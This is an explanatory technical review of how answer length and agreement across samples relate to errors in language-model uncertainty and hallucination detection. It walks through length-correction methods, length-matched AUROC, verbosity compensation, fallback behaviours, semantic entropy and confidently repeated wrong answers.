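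Dividing by length, as perplexity does, doesn't reliably remove its effect. Predictable extra words lower the average surprise per token, as in the bandstand example, but words that are hard to predict raise it. Llama's longer answers had higher perplexity and Mistral's had lower, so any fixed correction that suits one model would make the other's scores worse.

Perplexity's result for Mistral is also odd. If perplexity falls with length and ROUGE marks long answers wrong, high perplexity should go with answers marked right, and its AUROC should be below 0.5, but the table gives 0.852. The researchers may have chosen the direction of each score to suit the results. No AUROC in the paper's full tables is below 0.5, even though more than a dozen are within 0.03 of it. If so, anyone who treated high perplexity as a warning sign for Mistral would accept wrong answers as safe.

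### Regressing length out

Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, remove length from the score itself. They fit a straight line that predicts the uncertainty score from the length of the output, then subtract the prediction:

corrected score = u − (αL + β).

Suppose total surprise averages 2 + 0.5L for outputs of L tokens. A 10-token output with a surprise of 9 is 2 above the average for its length, and a 30-token output with a surprise of 15 is 2 below. The longer output is less certain by the raw score but more certain by the corrected score, which is the difference from the average.

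Fitting the line needs no grades, and the method suits tasks where quality has little to do with length. In translation, for example, output length mostly follows the length of the source sentence. Vashurin and colleagues tested each uncertainty score by discarding the most uncertain outputs first and tracking the quality of the rest. They rated the scores on a scale where 0 is no better than discarding at random and 1 is a perfect order. For Llama 3.1 8B translating Finnish into English, the correction raised the rating of total surprise from 0.19 to 0.47. The rating of a score based on word overlap between samples stayed at 0.37, since that score already had little relation to length.

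On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy really does fall as solutions get longer, probably because harder problems need more steps. Here the method fits a second line, which predicts quality from length, and subtracts that prediction too:

corrected score = u − (αL + β) − (δL + γ).

With δ negative, this makes long solutions look less certain again, but only as much as their accuracy justifies. (The score and the quality measure need comparable scales, or one trend will swamp the other.)

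The results on GSM8K show why this correction is better than simply removing the effect of length. Total surprise already rose with length, roughly as it should, and the correction barely changed its performance. Perplexity fell with length, so long solutions looked safer when they were riskier. The correction raised perplexity's result from 0.30 to 0.38 for Llama and from 0.25 to 0.36 for Gemma 2 9B.

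The correction did not always help. On news summaries, the best corrected score for Llama was no better than the best uncorrected one, and for translation from Russian the correction sometimes made total surprise slightly worse. A straight line can miss a curved relationship, although cubic curves performed about as well overall. The method also requires someone to decide in advance whether quality depends on length and, if it does, to collect graded examples.

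### Comparing answers of similar length

A length-matched evaluation keeps the same score but compares only outputs of similar length. *U-Space* divides the outputs for each model, dataset and random seed into ten equal groups by token count. It computes AUROC within each group, then averages the results, weighted by group size. A wrong answer of 2,000 tokens is thus compared with right answers of about 2,000 tokens, not 200.

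This would also expose the biased grader in the invented case above. Length has an AUROC of 0.5 among the short answers, and no AUROC can be computed among the long ones because they all fail. Matching removes the part of a grader's bias that depends on length alone.

*U-Space* applied the test to three reasoning models on four benchmarks. Length itself dropped from 68.6% to 52.4%, close to chance, as it should. TokUR, the strongest existing method before matching, fell from 69.6% to 60.2%. It adds up how much token probabilities change under small random changes to the model's weights. Average token entropy lost only 1.5 points, ending at 65.8%, and semantic entropy lost 1.8 points. Both scored higher than TokUR after matching.

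Matching answers by length leaves few errors in each group, which makes the AUROC noisy. Each benchmark had about 1,000 questions, so each group held about 100 answers. If a model gets 89% right, an average group contains 11 wrong answers, and the AUROC of a score unrelated to correctness has a standard error of about 0.09 in such a group. Groups of short answers contain fewer errors, yet weighting by group size gives a group with three errors as much influence as one with thirty. Wider groups would reduce the noise but remove less of the effect of length. The group with the longest answers is the most susceptible to this second problem, because its lengths vary most.

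### Padding a fixed answer

Matching relies on differences that happen to occur between answers. *U-Space* also changed length directly. The researchers gave Gemma 4 a set of 24 short factual questions, such as the colour of snow, and recorded its answers with an empty reasoning trace. They then filled the trace with a count ("1, 2, 3" and so on), using 100 lengths of up to 20,000 tokens, and placed the same answer after it. At each length they checked that the answer was still the model's greedy choice, so its correctness stayed fixed.

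Any systematic change in a score therefore came from the filler. Summed scores, including total surprise and TokUR, rose with every token. Averaged scores fell towards the filler's own value, which is low because the filler is very predictable.

Suppose an answer has three tokens with a total surprise of 3, and each filler token adds 0.001. After 20,000 filler tokens, the total is 23, nearly eight times as high, while the average has fallen from 1 to about 0.001. The total makes the model look much less certain and the average makes it look almost perfectly certain, although the answer is the same. Filler had little effect on scores that use only the probability of the first token, or on *U-Space*'s own reading of the model's internal state at the end of the trace, which changed modestly and then levelled off.

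The experiment shows that both sums and averages can change with length even when the answer stays the same. It doesn't show how much they change in normal use, because a count to 20,000 is unlike what a model writes when it is stuck on a hard problem. Every paragraph of real reasoning may contain information about the model's uncertainty, in which case a longer trace has more to add up or average. The researchers also left out semantic entropy, which needs newly sampled answers and so can't be tested with the answer held fixed.

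### When length is worth keeping

Controlling for length can discard the best available signal of error. Suppose all of a model's right answers have 5 tokens and all its wrong ones have 20. Length then identifies every wrong answer, but a length-matched evaluation has no right and wrong answers of similar length to compare. Regressing out length doesn't help either, because regressing length on itself leaves a residual of zero for every answer.

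Less extreme versions of this are common. If a model writes more when it doesn't know an answer, length is a sign of its uncertainty, and comparing only answers of equal length hides part of the effect. In GSM8K, length carries information about the difficulty of the problem. Someone deciding which solutions to check by hand should use that information if the relationship also holds for their problems.

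Removing the effect of length makes sense when the question is whether a score that requires extra computation adds anything to a token count, which requires none. TokUR needs five passes through the model, and it beat length by one point before answers were matched for length. *U-Space* reports results with and without matching, and both are useful for this comparison.

Answers have to be graded before the effect of length is removed. If *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* had measured quality with ROUGE, its second line would have included ROUGE's penalty for long answers, and the correction would have put back the bias it was meant to remove.

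## Short factual answers: when wrong answers run longer, and why

Using a grader that ignores length removes the bias from the measurement, but longer answers are still wrong somewhat more often. How much of this difference reflects missing knowledge depends on the model, the prompt and how many of the answers are refusals.

### Length scores for Llama and Mistral

The fullest test of length on short answers is in *The Illusion of Progress*. The researchers put 3,610 questions from NQ-Open, 3,842 from TriviaQA and 4,150 from SQuAD to Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. (SQuAD is a reading-comprehension set, but the models had to answer without its passages.) For each question they drew one answer at temperature 0.1, which GPT-4o mini graded, and ten more at temperature 1. Refusals counted as hallucinations. These are the AUROCs for the prompt with five worked examples:

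| Model and score | NQ-Open | SQuAD | TriviaQA | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama: greedy length | 0.686 | 0.687 | 0.640 | 0.671 |
| Llama: mean sampled length | 0.730 | 0.716 | 0.716 | 0.721 |
| Llama: length spread | 0.727 | 0.721 | 0.806 | 0.751 |
| Llama: semantic entropy | 0.730 | 0.741 | 0.849 | 0.773 |
| Llama: perplexity | 0.767 | 0.758 | 0.826 | 0.784 |
| Mistral: greedy length | 0.664 | 0.685 | 0.729 | 0.693 |
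| Mistral: mean sampled length | 0.683 | 0.705 | 0.750 | 0.713 |
| Mistral: length spread | 0.577 | 0.589 | 0.665 | 0.610 |
| Mistral: semantic entropy | 0.734 | 0.698 | 0.765 | 0.732 |
| Mistral: perplexity | 0.632 | 0.636 | 0.637 | 0.635 |

Wrong answers tend to be longer for both models on all three question sets. Semantic entropy still outperforms every length score in four of the six combinations of model and question set, although the paper claims that simple length scores "rival or exceed" detectors of this kind. Mean sampled length beats semantic entropy once, for Mistral on SQuAD, and ties with it once, for Llama on NQ-Open. Mean sampled length also needs the same ten samples as semantic entropy, so it saves only the step of comparing their meanings.

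Length spread works particularly well for Llama, where it comes close to semantic entropy, but for Mistral it has the lowest mean AUROC of all the scores the paper tests. The choice of questions can't explain the gap of 0.14 between the two models, because each set has thousands of questions and the standard error of an AUROC is only about 0.01. Only the Llama results therefore support the paper's general claim that length spread is particularly effective.

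Without the worked examples, every length score has a lower mean:

| Mean AUROC | Llama, with examples | Llama, without | Mistral, with examples | Mistral, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy length | 0.671 | 0.643 | 0.693 | 0.644 |
| Mean sampled length | 0.721 | 0.680 | 0.713 | 0.645 |
| Length spread | 0.751 | 0.675 | 0.610 | 0.530 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.760 | 0.732 | 0.712 |

When Mistral is given no examples, the spread of its answer lengths scores 0.512 on NQ-Open and 0.505 on SQuAD, close to guessing. Semantic entropy's score drops much less without examples, presumably because the measure ignores differences in wording.

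### Why length spread might fail on Mistral

The paper doesn't explain the difference between the models. One possible explanation is variation in wording. Length spread works best when a model that knows the answer gives it in the same form every time. Suppose a model knows that *Pride and Prejudice* came out in 1813, but half of its ten samples say just "1813" and the other half are 12-word sentences. The length spread is 5.8 words. If another question draws ten conflicting guesses, five of one word and five of two, the spread is only 0.53 words, so the model looks more uncertain about the answer it knows.

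The grades suggest that Mistral's answers vary more in this way. ROUGE fails a correct answer when it is inside a long sentence, so a large gap between ROUGE and the model grader suggests wordy correct answers. Without examples, ROUGE passed 24.2% of Llama's NQ-Open answers and the model grader passed 43.2%. With examples, that gap shrank to about one percentage point. Mistral's gap shrank from 31 points to 15, so it seems to have used the short format only part of the time.

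This fits the results for both models, since the AUROC of length spread rose when the prompt included examples. It is still a conjecture, because the paper doesn't report how much lengths vary on questions each model answers correctly.

### How much refusals could explain

On NQ-Open, the worked examples also led to 553 more refusals and about 505 fewer right answers from Llama, so it may have refused many questions it would otherwise have got right. Because refusals are usually longer than the one- or two-word answers in this setting, they could account for part of the link between length and error.

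The published figures put a limit on how much this matters. AUROC is an average over wrong answers, so it splits into two parts:

AUROC = r × A(refusals) + (1 − r) × A(false answers),

where r is the share of refusals among the answers graded wrong, and each A is the AUROC with only that kind of wrong answer included. Suppose, as the extreme case, that every refusal is longer than every right answer. Then A(refusals) is 1, and solving for A(false answers) gives the lowest AUROC that greedy length could have without refusals.

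| Model and question set | Refusals among wrong answers | AUROC of greedy length | Lowest possible without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, NQ-Open | 27% | 0.686 | 0.57 |
| Llama, SQuAD | 27% | 0.687 | 0.57 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 8% | 0.640 | 0.61 |
| Mistral, NQ-Open | 5% | 0.664 | 0.65 |
| Mistral, SQuAD | 7% | 0.685 | 0.66 |
| Mistral, TriviaQA | 1% | 0.729 | 0.73 |

Refusals could account for more than half of the signal for Llama on NQ-Open and SQuAD. They could account for very little of it for Mistral, so Mistral's false answers are longer than its correct ones even apart from refusals.

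The change between prompts supports the same conclusion. Adding examples to the prompt raised the AUROC of Llama's greedy answer length on the two datasets where refusals rose most, but lowered it from 0.691 to 0.640 on TriviaQA.

This objection is weaker for length spread on TriviaQA. By the same calculation, excluding the questions Llama refused could lower its 0.806 to no less than 0.79. Some of the ten samples may still be refusals when the low-temperature answer isn't, and the paper doesn't count those. But a model that refuses a question in some samples and answers it in others is uncertain, so the length spread this causes is a legitimate signal.

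Requests for clarification from newer models cause a similar problem. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, 142 factual questions in two forms. One was complete and the other lacked the thing it asked about, as in "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined on 33.7% of the incomplete questions. The two raters first marked many of these replies as wrong answers. A later check moved 238 replies to incomplete questions into a separate category, nearly as many as the 245 or so wrong answers that remained. The study doesn't compare the lengths of right and wrong answers, but such a comparison using the original labels would largely measure the length of clarification requests.

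### A study that ranked length last

Santilli and colleagues found that answer length ranked last among the methods they compared when a model graded the answers. This conflicts less with *The Illusion of Progress* than it seems to. Santilli's group tested only the length of a single greedy answer, not mean sampled length or length spread, and for Llama, greedy length is also the weakest of the five scores in the first table. A score can also rank last and still have an AUROC well above 0.5.

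The prompts also differed, and this difference probably matters most. Santilli's group asked for a complete sentence. In "The capital of France is Paris", the question determines five of the six words, so the answer's length depends more on the question than on the model's knowledge. The sentence format would also make refusals harder to detect by length, because a nine-word refusal is much longer than a one-word answer but about as long as a full-sentence one.

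The choice of models is a weaker explanation. Santilli's group used Falcon 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and two versions of Mistral 7B, one of which *The Illusion of Progress* also tested. For that version, greedy length reached 0.644 even without worked examples. Santilli's group also gave the models the SQuAD passages. A model that can look up the answer makes different mistakes from one that must remember it, and there is less reason to expect those mistakes to be long. Because the two studies differ in all these ways at once, we can't tell from their results how much each difference contributes.

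*The First Token Knows* offers indirect evidence from Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, using 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and 1,000 from PopQA, another set of short factual questions. A larger Qwen model graded the answers. The paper reports how strongly confidence in the first token correlates with answer length, before and after controlling for correctness. It gives no AUROC for length, but one can be estimated from these correlations, the models' accuracy and the AUROC of first-token confidence. If the scores were normally distributed, length alone would have an AUROC of roughly 0.58 to 0.65 across the six combinations of model and dataset. Lengths are skewed, so the estimate is crude, but it suggests a weak signal that extends to a third model.

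In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), Agnimo, Korba and colleagues compared 46 uncertainty scores with a simple token count on Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B. Their short-answer test excludes refusals, which is the cleanest way to handle them. Token count was among the seven scores with the highest average AUROC over four tasks. That average is weak evidence about short answers, because two of the tasks involve long texts and a third asks about things that don't exist, so the correct response is to refuse.

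The same study found that the ranking of scores on the short-answer task was fairly similar from one model to another (a rank correlation of 0.66) but changed almost completely between tasks (0.09 to 0.13). In *The Illusion of Progress*, by contrast, length spread changes more between the two models than between question sets. None of these later studies measures length spread, so the figures for it still describe only two models from 2024.

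### Verbosity compensation

*Verbosity ≠ Veracity* (Zhang, Das and Zhang, 2024) gives one possible explanation for long wrong answers. It describes "verbosity compensation", in which a model told to be concise writes an answer that could be shortened without losing any meaning, and compares this to the way people hesitate when they are unsure.

The researchers tested 14 models of the time, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, on about 2,400 questions. Most of the questions came with a source text, such as a research paper or a film script, and the rest were exam questions with the answer options as hints. The prompt asked for a single phrase if possible. Every reference answer had at most three words, so they counted any response of more than three tokens as verbose.

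By this rule all 14 models were verbose some of the time. Llama 3 70B had the lowest average rate, 13.62%. GPT-4o averaged 29.39%, and the 50.40% that the paper's abstract gives for GPT-4 comes from questions about books and films alone. (The stated average for Mistral 7B, 74.19%, is also too high: the five rates in its own row average 53.6%.)

Zhang and colleagues graded responses by recall, the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the response. Verbose responses had lower recall in 63 of the 70 combinations of model and question set, by 12 points on average. Extra words can't lower recall and may raise it by chance, so the length penalty that affects ROUGE-L F1 doesn't explain this gap. Some exceptions were large, and Gemini 1.5 Flash's verbose answers about books and films had recall 9 points higher than its other answers on those topics.

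The three-token rule is a crude version of the definition. It counts "The capital is Paris" as verbose, although the answer is correct and shows no sign of doubt. Such answers raise the verbose group's average recall, so they would make the gap look smaller than it is. Differences between the questions could instead widen the gap. A question with a three-word answer is more likely than one with a one-word answer to draw a response of more than three tokens, and it may also be harder to match in full.

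The researchers sorted verbose answers that were at least partly wrong into five types, with these examples:

| Type | Question | Reference | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | What is the size of the dataset? | 3029 | It is very large |
| Repeating the question | Which genus has more species, Dracula or Pistacia? | Dracula | Pistacia has more species |
| Listing several answers | What costumes are the teenagers forced to wear? | Bunny costumes | Pig, donkey, rabbit |
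| Extra detail | Which NFL player holds the record for the 40-yard dash? | Jakeem Grant | Chris Johnson 4.24 seconds |
| Extra formatting | What types of activities occur? | Alleged phenomena | "Disappearances folklore" |

Only the vague answer and the list look like ways to cover for missing knowledge. The wrong answer in the second row is just as long as the correct "Dracula has more species" would be. The mix of types also varied widely. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, repetition of the question made up 67.86% of the cases on exam questions, while the most common type on research papers was the list, at 47.62%. These shares cover only wrong or incomplete answers, so they don't show whether any type is rarer among right ones.

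Hedges such as "I think" or "might" are a poor guide to errors in more recent models. Sadi and colleagues found that 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge. The strength of the hedging distinguished right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.56).

### From an unsure first token to a longer answer

Zhang and colleagues also proposed a mechanism. When a model is confident, one informative token stands out at the start of the answer. When it is uncertain, the probabilities are flatter and the informative tokens don't rank high, so the model starts with a safe opening, such as a word from the question. An answer can't grammatically stop after an opening like "Average", so the model has to keep writing.

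Their evidence for this step is an illustration contrasting the first-token probabilities of a confident answer and an uncertain one. They have broader evidence that length and uncertainty go together. In all four models they examined, average uncertainty rose with response length, most sharply at around three tokens. They measured uncertainty by perplexity in three open models and by disagreement between samples in a closed one. However, *The Illusion of Progress* found that Mistral's longer answers had lower perplexity.

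The correlations in *The First Token Knows* are a better test of the mechanism. The paper computes first-token confidence from the entropy over the 100 most probable tokens, and this confidence predicts whether an answer is right with a mean AUROC of 0.820. So flatter distributions for the first token go with more errors. But first-token confidence correlates only weakly with length (−0.11 to −0.25), accounting for at most about 6% of the variation in length.

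After controlling for correctness, the correlation on PopQA falls to nearly zero (−0.02 to −0.04). Wrong answers that start unsure are therefore hardly longer than wrong answers that start confidently, which suggests that unsure openings are not the main cause of the extra length. On TriviaQA, a correlation of about −0.18 remains for Llama and Mistral, so unsure openings may explain some of the extra length there.

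### Running out of facts

In *From Loops to Oops* (2024), Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues studied what models do when they have nothing correct left to write. They distinguished three "fallback behaviours": repeating earlier text word for word, producing degenerate text that follows a pattern with small changes, and hallucinating.

In the main experiment, models were prompted for 25 answers to each of 95 list questions, which had at most 15 correct answers each. One prompt began a list of 25 colours in the Olympic rings, which have five. The models almost always listed correct items first, then invented ones, and finally repeated themselves. Within the Pythia family, a series of models that differ mainly in size, larger models invented more items and repeated fewer. The same shift occurred with more training text and at higher sampling temperatures, so raising the temperature to reduce repetition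 can make text less accurate.

Asking for 25 items forces errors, so the researchers also removed the number from the prompt. The average number of invented items still rose from 2.9 in smaller Pythia models to 6.2 in larger ones, and the number of repeated items fell from 16.4 to 9.7. Nearly all the instruction-tuned models invented more items when told to list only facts they were sure of.

These experiments link length to error in a different way from verbosity compensation. The model keeps writing after its knowledge has run out, so a longer output has more room for mistakes. This explanation fits lists and biographies, but it explains much less about questions with one-word answers, because the model needs only one fact and any mistake in the answer comes at the start.

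### Snowballing

One of the two explanations that *The Illusion of Progress* offers for long wrong answers is snowballing, in which an early mistake leads a model to add further false statements. The paper cites earlier work on the effect but doesn't test it. In the fallback experiments, invented items tend to follow one another. This pattern fits snowballing, but it fits equally well with a model that has no correct items left.

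The position of the extra words could help show which explanation is right. If an uncertain model stalls, it should write more before it gives an answer, or never give one. If errors snowball, the extra words should come after the answer. For example, "The architect of the bandstand was, according to local records, John Smith" delays the name, while "John Smith, who also designed the town hall" builds on it. Counting tokens before and after the name in right and wrong answers would show which pattern is more common. *The Illusion of Progress* reports only total lengths, which can't distinguish the two patterns.

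### Length as a habit

Models also write at length for reasons unrelated to what they know. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) presents a benchmark for unnecessary length and finds that many models answer incomplete prompts with long, generic advice. The paper attributes this to a built-in tendency to offer help rather than to a lack of knowledge. It cites earlier evidence that preference training can reward responses for looking thorough, even when the extra text doesn't make them more correct. Newer and more capable models were not reliably briefer.

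Small changes to a prompt can greatly affect the length of the answer. In another part of their study, Sadi and colleagues asked models 50 medical questions with and without a short statement of who was asking. Answers were about 45% longer when the user claimed to be a patient, a physician or a researcher than when the user was anonymous. The questions were the same, so differences in the models' knowledge of the subject can't explain the increase.

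Answer length also differs between models. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), a study of hallucination detectors, gave several models the same prompt and TriviaQA questions. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 24.5 tokens on average, Llama 3.1 8B wrote 8.7 and Mistral Nemo 12B wrote 5.5. If the answers were pooled, many of the long ones would probably be correct, simply because the largest model wrote the most. Length can be informative only when compared with what a given model usually writes for a given prompt.

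Padding can explain why a model's wrong answers are longer than its right ones only if the model pads more when it can't answer the question. That is plausible, since generic background is easy to produce when the specific fact is missing, but the benchmark's results on incomplete prompts don't show that it happens on complete factual questions.

### When an unsure model writes less

A model that doesn't know the answer can also give a short guess. The chest X-ray study *HalluCXR* divided all responses into five groups by length. The shortest group (55 to 173 characters) had a hallucination rate of 59.1%, compared with 34.6% in the next group. The paper attributes the high rate to BiomedCLIP, a medical model whose outputs were short and often wrong, so a rule that trusted short answers would have accepted its errors.

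Guesses on incomplete questions can look just as plain. When the models in *Wrong with Confidence* answered such a question instead of asking for clarification, more than half of their answers were wrong, and only 5.7% mentioned the missing information or stated the model's assumptions.

The instruction-tuned Llama 3 70B was an exception in the fallback experiments because it often ended its list early or changed the subject, so it produced fewer correct, invented and repeated items. Ivgi and colleagues note that instruction-tuned models are generally more likely than base models to produce the end token. A short output from such a model may mean it has run out of facts.

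The effect of refusals likewise depends on how the model words them. "Unknown" is shorter than most names, dates and titles. If a prompt tells the model to write that one word whenever it isn't sure, and the grader counts refusals as errors, many of the wrong answers will be among the shortest. The AUROC of length could then fall below 0.5 even if every false answer were longer than every right one. In that case, it would be 0.4 if refusals made up 60% of the wrong answers and were all shorter than any right answer.

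## Agreement across samples, and errors that every sample repeats

The bandstand dates showed that comparing the content of the samples can reveal a guess when comparing their lengths doesn't. Comparing content still can't detect a wrong answer that every sample repeats.

### Semantic entropy on two questions

Suppose someone draws ten answers from a model to each of two questions, one asking for the capital of Australia and the other for the founder of a small town's brass band. The model has learned the capital, but its answers about the founder are guesses.

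| Number of samples | Capital of Australia | Founder of the band |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Canberra | John Smith |
| 3 | It is Canberra | Mary Jones |
| 3 | The capital is Canberra | Peter Brown |

A second language model judges which answers imply each other. The three phrasings of "Canberra" all imply one another, so the ten samples form one group with a share of 1, and the semantic entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0.

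"John Smith" and "Mary Jones" don't imply each other, so the answers to the second question fall into three groups with shares of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The entropy is −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.3 ln 0.3), or 1.09.

Comparing the exact wording would have given both questions a score of 1.09. Length spread ranks them in the wrong order, with 1.35 words for the capital question and zero for the founder question.

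Samples can also disagree because the question is ambiguous, as with "Who played Spiderman?" *Semantic Volume* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests for ambiguity separately by having a language model rewrite the question 20 times and measuring how far apart the versions are in meaning. If they are far apart, the model should ask which film the user means. The paper does not cover confident hallucinations, such as ten samples that all name Sydney as Australia's capital.

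### Errors that leave nothing to compare

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied such errors directly. They call an error self-consistent if the greedy answer is wrong and fifteen samples, drawn at temperature 0.5, all have the same meaning as it. Their questions came from TriviaQA and from SciQ, a set of science questions. For each model they built one test set whose only errors were self-consistent and another whose only errors were inconsistent, with equal numbers of errors in each. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ:

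| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.461 | 0.882 |
| Average token log-probability | 0.633 | 0.819 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.625 | 0.763 |
| Probe of the model's internal state | 0.792 | 0.925 |

Semantic entropy scored between 0.363 and 0.543 on self-consistent errors and between 0.821 and 0.923 on other errors, across four models and both question sets.

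Much of this collapse follows from how the errors were defined. The researchers selected errors on which fifteen samples agreed, then computed semantic entropy from ten samples at the same temperature. If every such error scores 0, none can score higher than a right answer, and the AUROC is half the share of right answers that also score 0. On that assumption, an AUROC of 0.461 means that 92% of the right answers scored 0 too. The drop in the other three detectors is more informative because they don't compare samples. It suggests that models also assign high probability to these errors and endorse them when asked.

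The number of errors that count as self-consistent depends on the sampling settings. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model gives a wrong one-token answer with probability 0.8 and the right one with probability 0.2. Fifteen samples would all be wrong 3.5% of the time. At temperature 0.5, the wrong answer's probability rises to 0.94, and all fifteen would be wrong 40% of the time. Sampling at a higher temperature might therefore expose some of the self-consistent errors in this study.

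Tan and colleagues also counted both kinds of error in nine Llama and Qwen models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. If that trend continues, comparing samples will miss a growing share of the remaining errors.

### How often the agreed answer is wrong

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 samples collected by 53 participants in a graduate computer science course, who put each question to versions of GPT-4.1 50 times. The questions came from AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions. For every combination of model, prompt and question set, agreement (the share of samples that give the most common answer) correlated with whether that answer was right, but the rank correlations were only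 0.20 to 0.59.

The table gives the results on GPQA Diamond. The Claude figures come from a smaller check, with ten samples for each of 48 questions.

| Model | Majority answer wrong, all questions | Majority answer wrong, agreement of at least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 60% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step | 42% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 48% |
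| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42% | 36% |

GPT-4.1 reached an agreement of 0.8 on 77% of the questions, more than either smaller version, but it was no more accurate than GPT-4.1 mini. Trusting only its high-agreement answers would have lowered the error rate by just four points.

The participants wrote their own prompts and didn't record exact model versions. Some GPQA questions may also have wrong reference answers, which would make a correct answer that the model repeats look like a confident error. Ding reran part of the comparison on 48 questions, with the model versions recorded. GPT-4.1's answers again agreed with each other more than GPT-4.1 mini's did (0.89 against 0.82), and both models were right on 48% of the questions.

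Agreement across samples can be nearly useless as a sign of correctness when a model knows very little. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 samples for each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions. When at least three-quarters of Qwen2.5 7B's samples agreed, the shared answer was right 52.5% of the time, compared with 33.9% when fewer than half agreed. For Llama 3 8B, the figures were 28.6% and 30.4%, not much above the 25% expected from guessing.

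Agreement is a better guide when models know most of the answers. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 800 finance questions. They compared each answer with the answers to three variants of the question, such as paraphrases, translations or versions with the options reordered. An agreement score of 1 means the answers were identical. By their counts, 5.8% of answers were wrong when agreement was at least 0.8, and 34% were wrong when it was lower.

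Even so, 60% of all errors were in the high-agreement group, because about 90% of all answers were. A stricter threshold hardly helps, since raising it from 0.8 to 1 removes only about 4% of these errors. (The paper also states that 77.7% of them were identical in every variant. That is hard to square with 96% of them passing a threshold that requires identical answers.)

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested eight reasoning models on 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test, taking five samples per question from each model. It reports that the stronger models typically repeated a wrong answer all five times, but its figures for GPT-5 suggest otherwise. About 28 of that model's first answers were wrong, and most of the five samples were right on 18 of those questions, so the samples must have disagreed there.

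### Agreement on a letter

On multiple-choice questions, samples can agree because the model tends to pick the option in a certain position. A model that always picks C, whatever the question, has perfect agreement but is right about a quarter of the time when there are four options. This bias can't be detected by drawing more samples with the options in the same order.

Ding tested for position effects by shuffling the options of 48 GPQA questions into two new orders each. GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer had the same content in the original order and both new ones on only 35% of the questions, compared with 56% for GPT-4.1. Both models chose D about 15% of the time, whichever option was there, although D was the correct answer to a quarter of the questions in the original order.

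Shuffling also seemed to lower accuracy, from 50% to 29% for GPT-4.1 mini and from 46% to 39% for GPT-4.1. These drops are less certain, because the confidence intervals overlap. A preference for certain letters doesn't fully explain them, since the correct answers were spread evenly over the four letters before the shuffle. The models may have seen the questions during training with the answer options in their published order, or the drops may be partly due to chance.

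On the law school questions, by contrast, shuffling the options had no significant effect on the accuracy of any of the eight models in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*. For the six stronger models, between 0.5% and 6.2% of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. These models were right on more than 90% of the questions, so they rarely needed to guess. The two small models were right about 60% of the time, and a quarter or more of their answers changed, but about as many became right as became wrong. Position effects therefore seem to vary between models and tests. Reordering the options between samples is an easy way to check whether agreement depends on position.

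### The same weights with reasoning on and off

Reasoning models usually also differ from other models in training data and size, which makes it hard to tell how reasoning affects agreement. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) avoided this problem by using Qwen3, which can answer with or without a reasoning trace from the same weights. The study tested the 8B and 32B versions on 1,171 problems from five benchmarks. It drew eight samples per problem in each mode at temperature 0.6 and graded them by exact match.

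The main measure is the collision index, the chance that two wrong answers picked at random from the samples for one problem are the same:

C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)],

where n is the number of wrong samples and nₐ is the number that give the particular wrong answer a. Suppose two of eight samples are right and the other six give 12, 12, 12, 12, 15 and 18. Then n is 6, the counts are 4, 1 and 1, and C is (4 × 3 + 0 + 0) / (6 × 5) = 0.4. Six different wrong answers would give 0, and six identical ones would give 1. Right answers don't enter the formula. The study averages C over all problems with at least two wrong samples.

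| Benchmark | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, open answers | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AIME, open answers | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| AMC, open answers | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.163 | 0.594 |
| GPQA Diamond, four options | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.609 | 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro, ten options | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.590 | 0.771 |

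The index rose in all ten comparisons, with a median increase of 0.133. If reasoning made no difference and the comparisons were independent, the chance of ten rises would be 1 in 1,024. The comparisons aren't fully independent, because the same two models appear throughout. Only six of the ten rises have confidence intervals that exclude zero, so the evidence comes mainly from the index rising every time.

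Reasoning also made the models much more accurate, which could distort the comparison. On MATH-500, the 8B model gave at least two wrong answers on 117 problems without reasoning and on 25 with it. Those 25 might be problems where one wrong answer is unusually likely. Althoubi therefore repeated the analysis using only problems on which the model gave at least two wrong answers both with and without reasoning. The index still rose in all nine comparisons with enough problems, by a median of 0.124. The tenth comparison, the 32B model on AMC, had shown the largest rise in the original analysis but had only seven such problems.

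Position effects can't explain the rise on the three mathematics benchmarks, which have no answer options. Althoubi argues that they can't explain it in multiple choice either, because the weights and prompt are the same in both modes. That argument is weaker, because a preference for a letter could have more influence after a long trace than right after the question.

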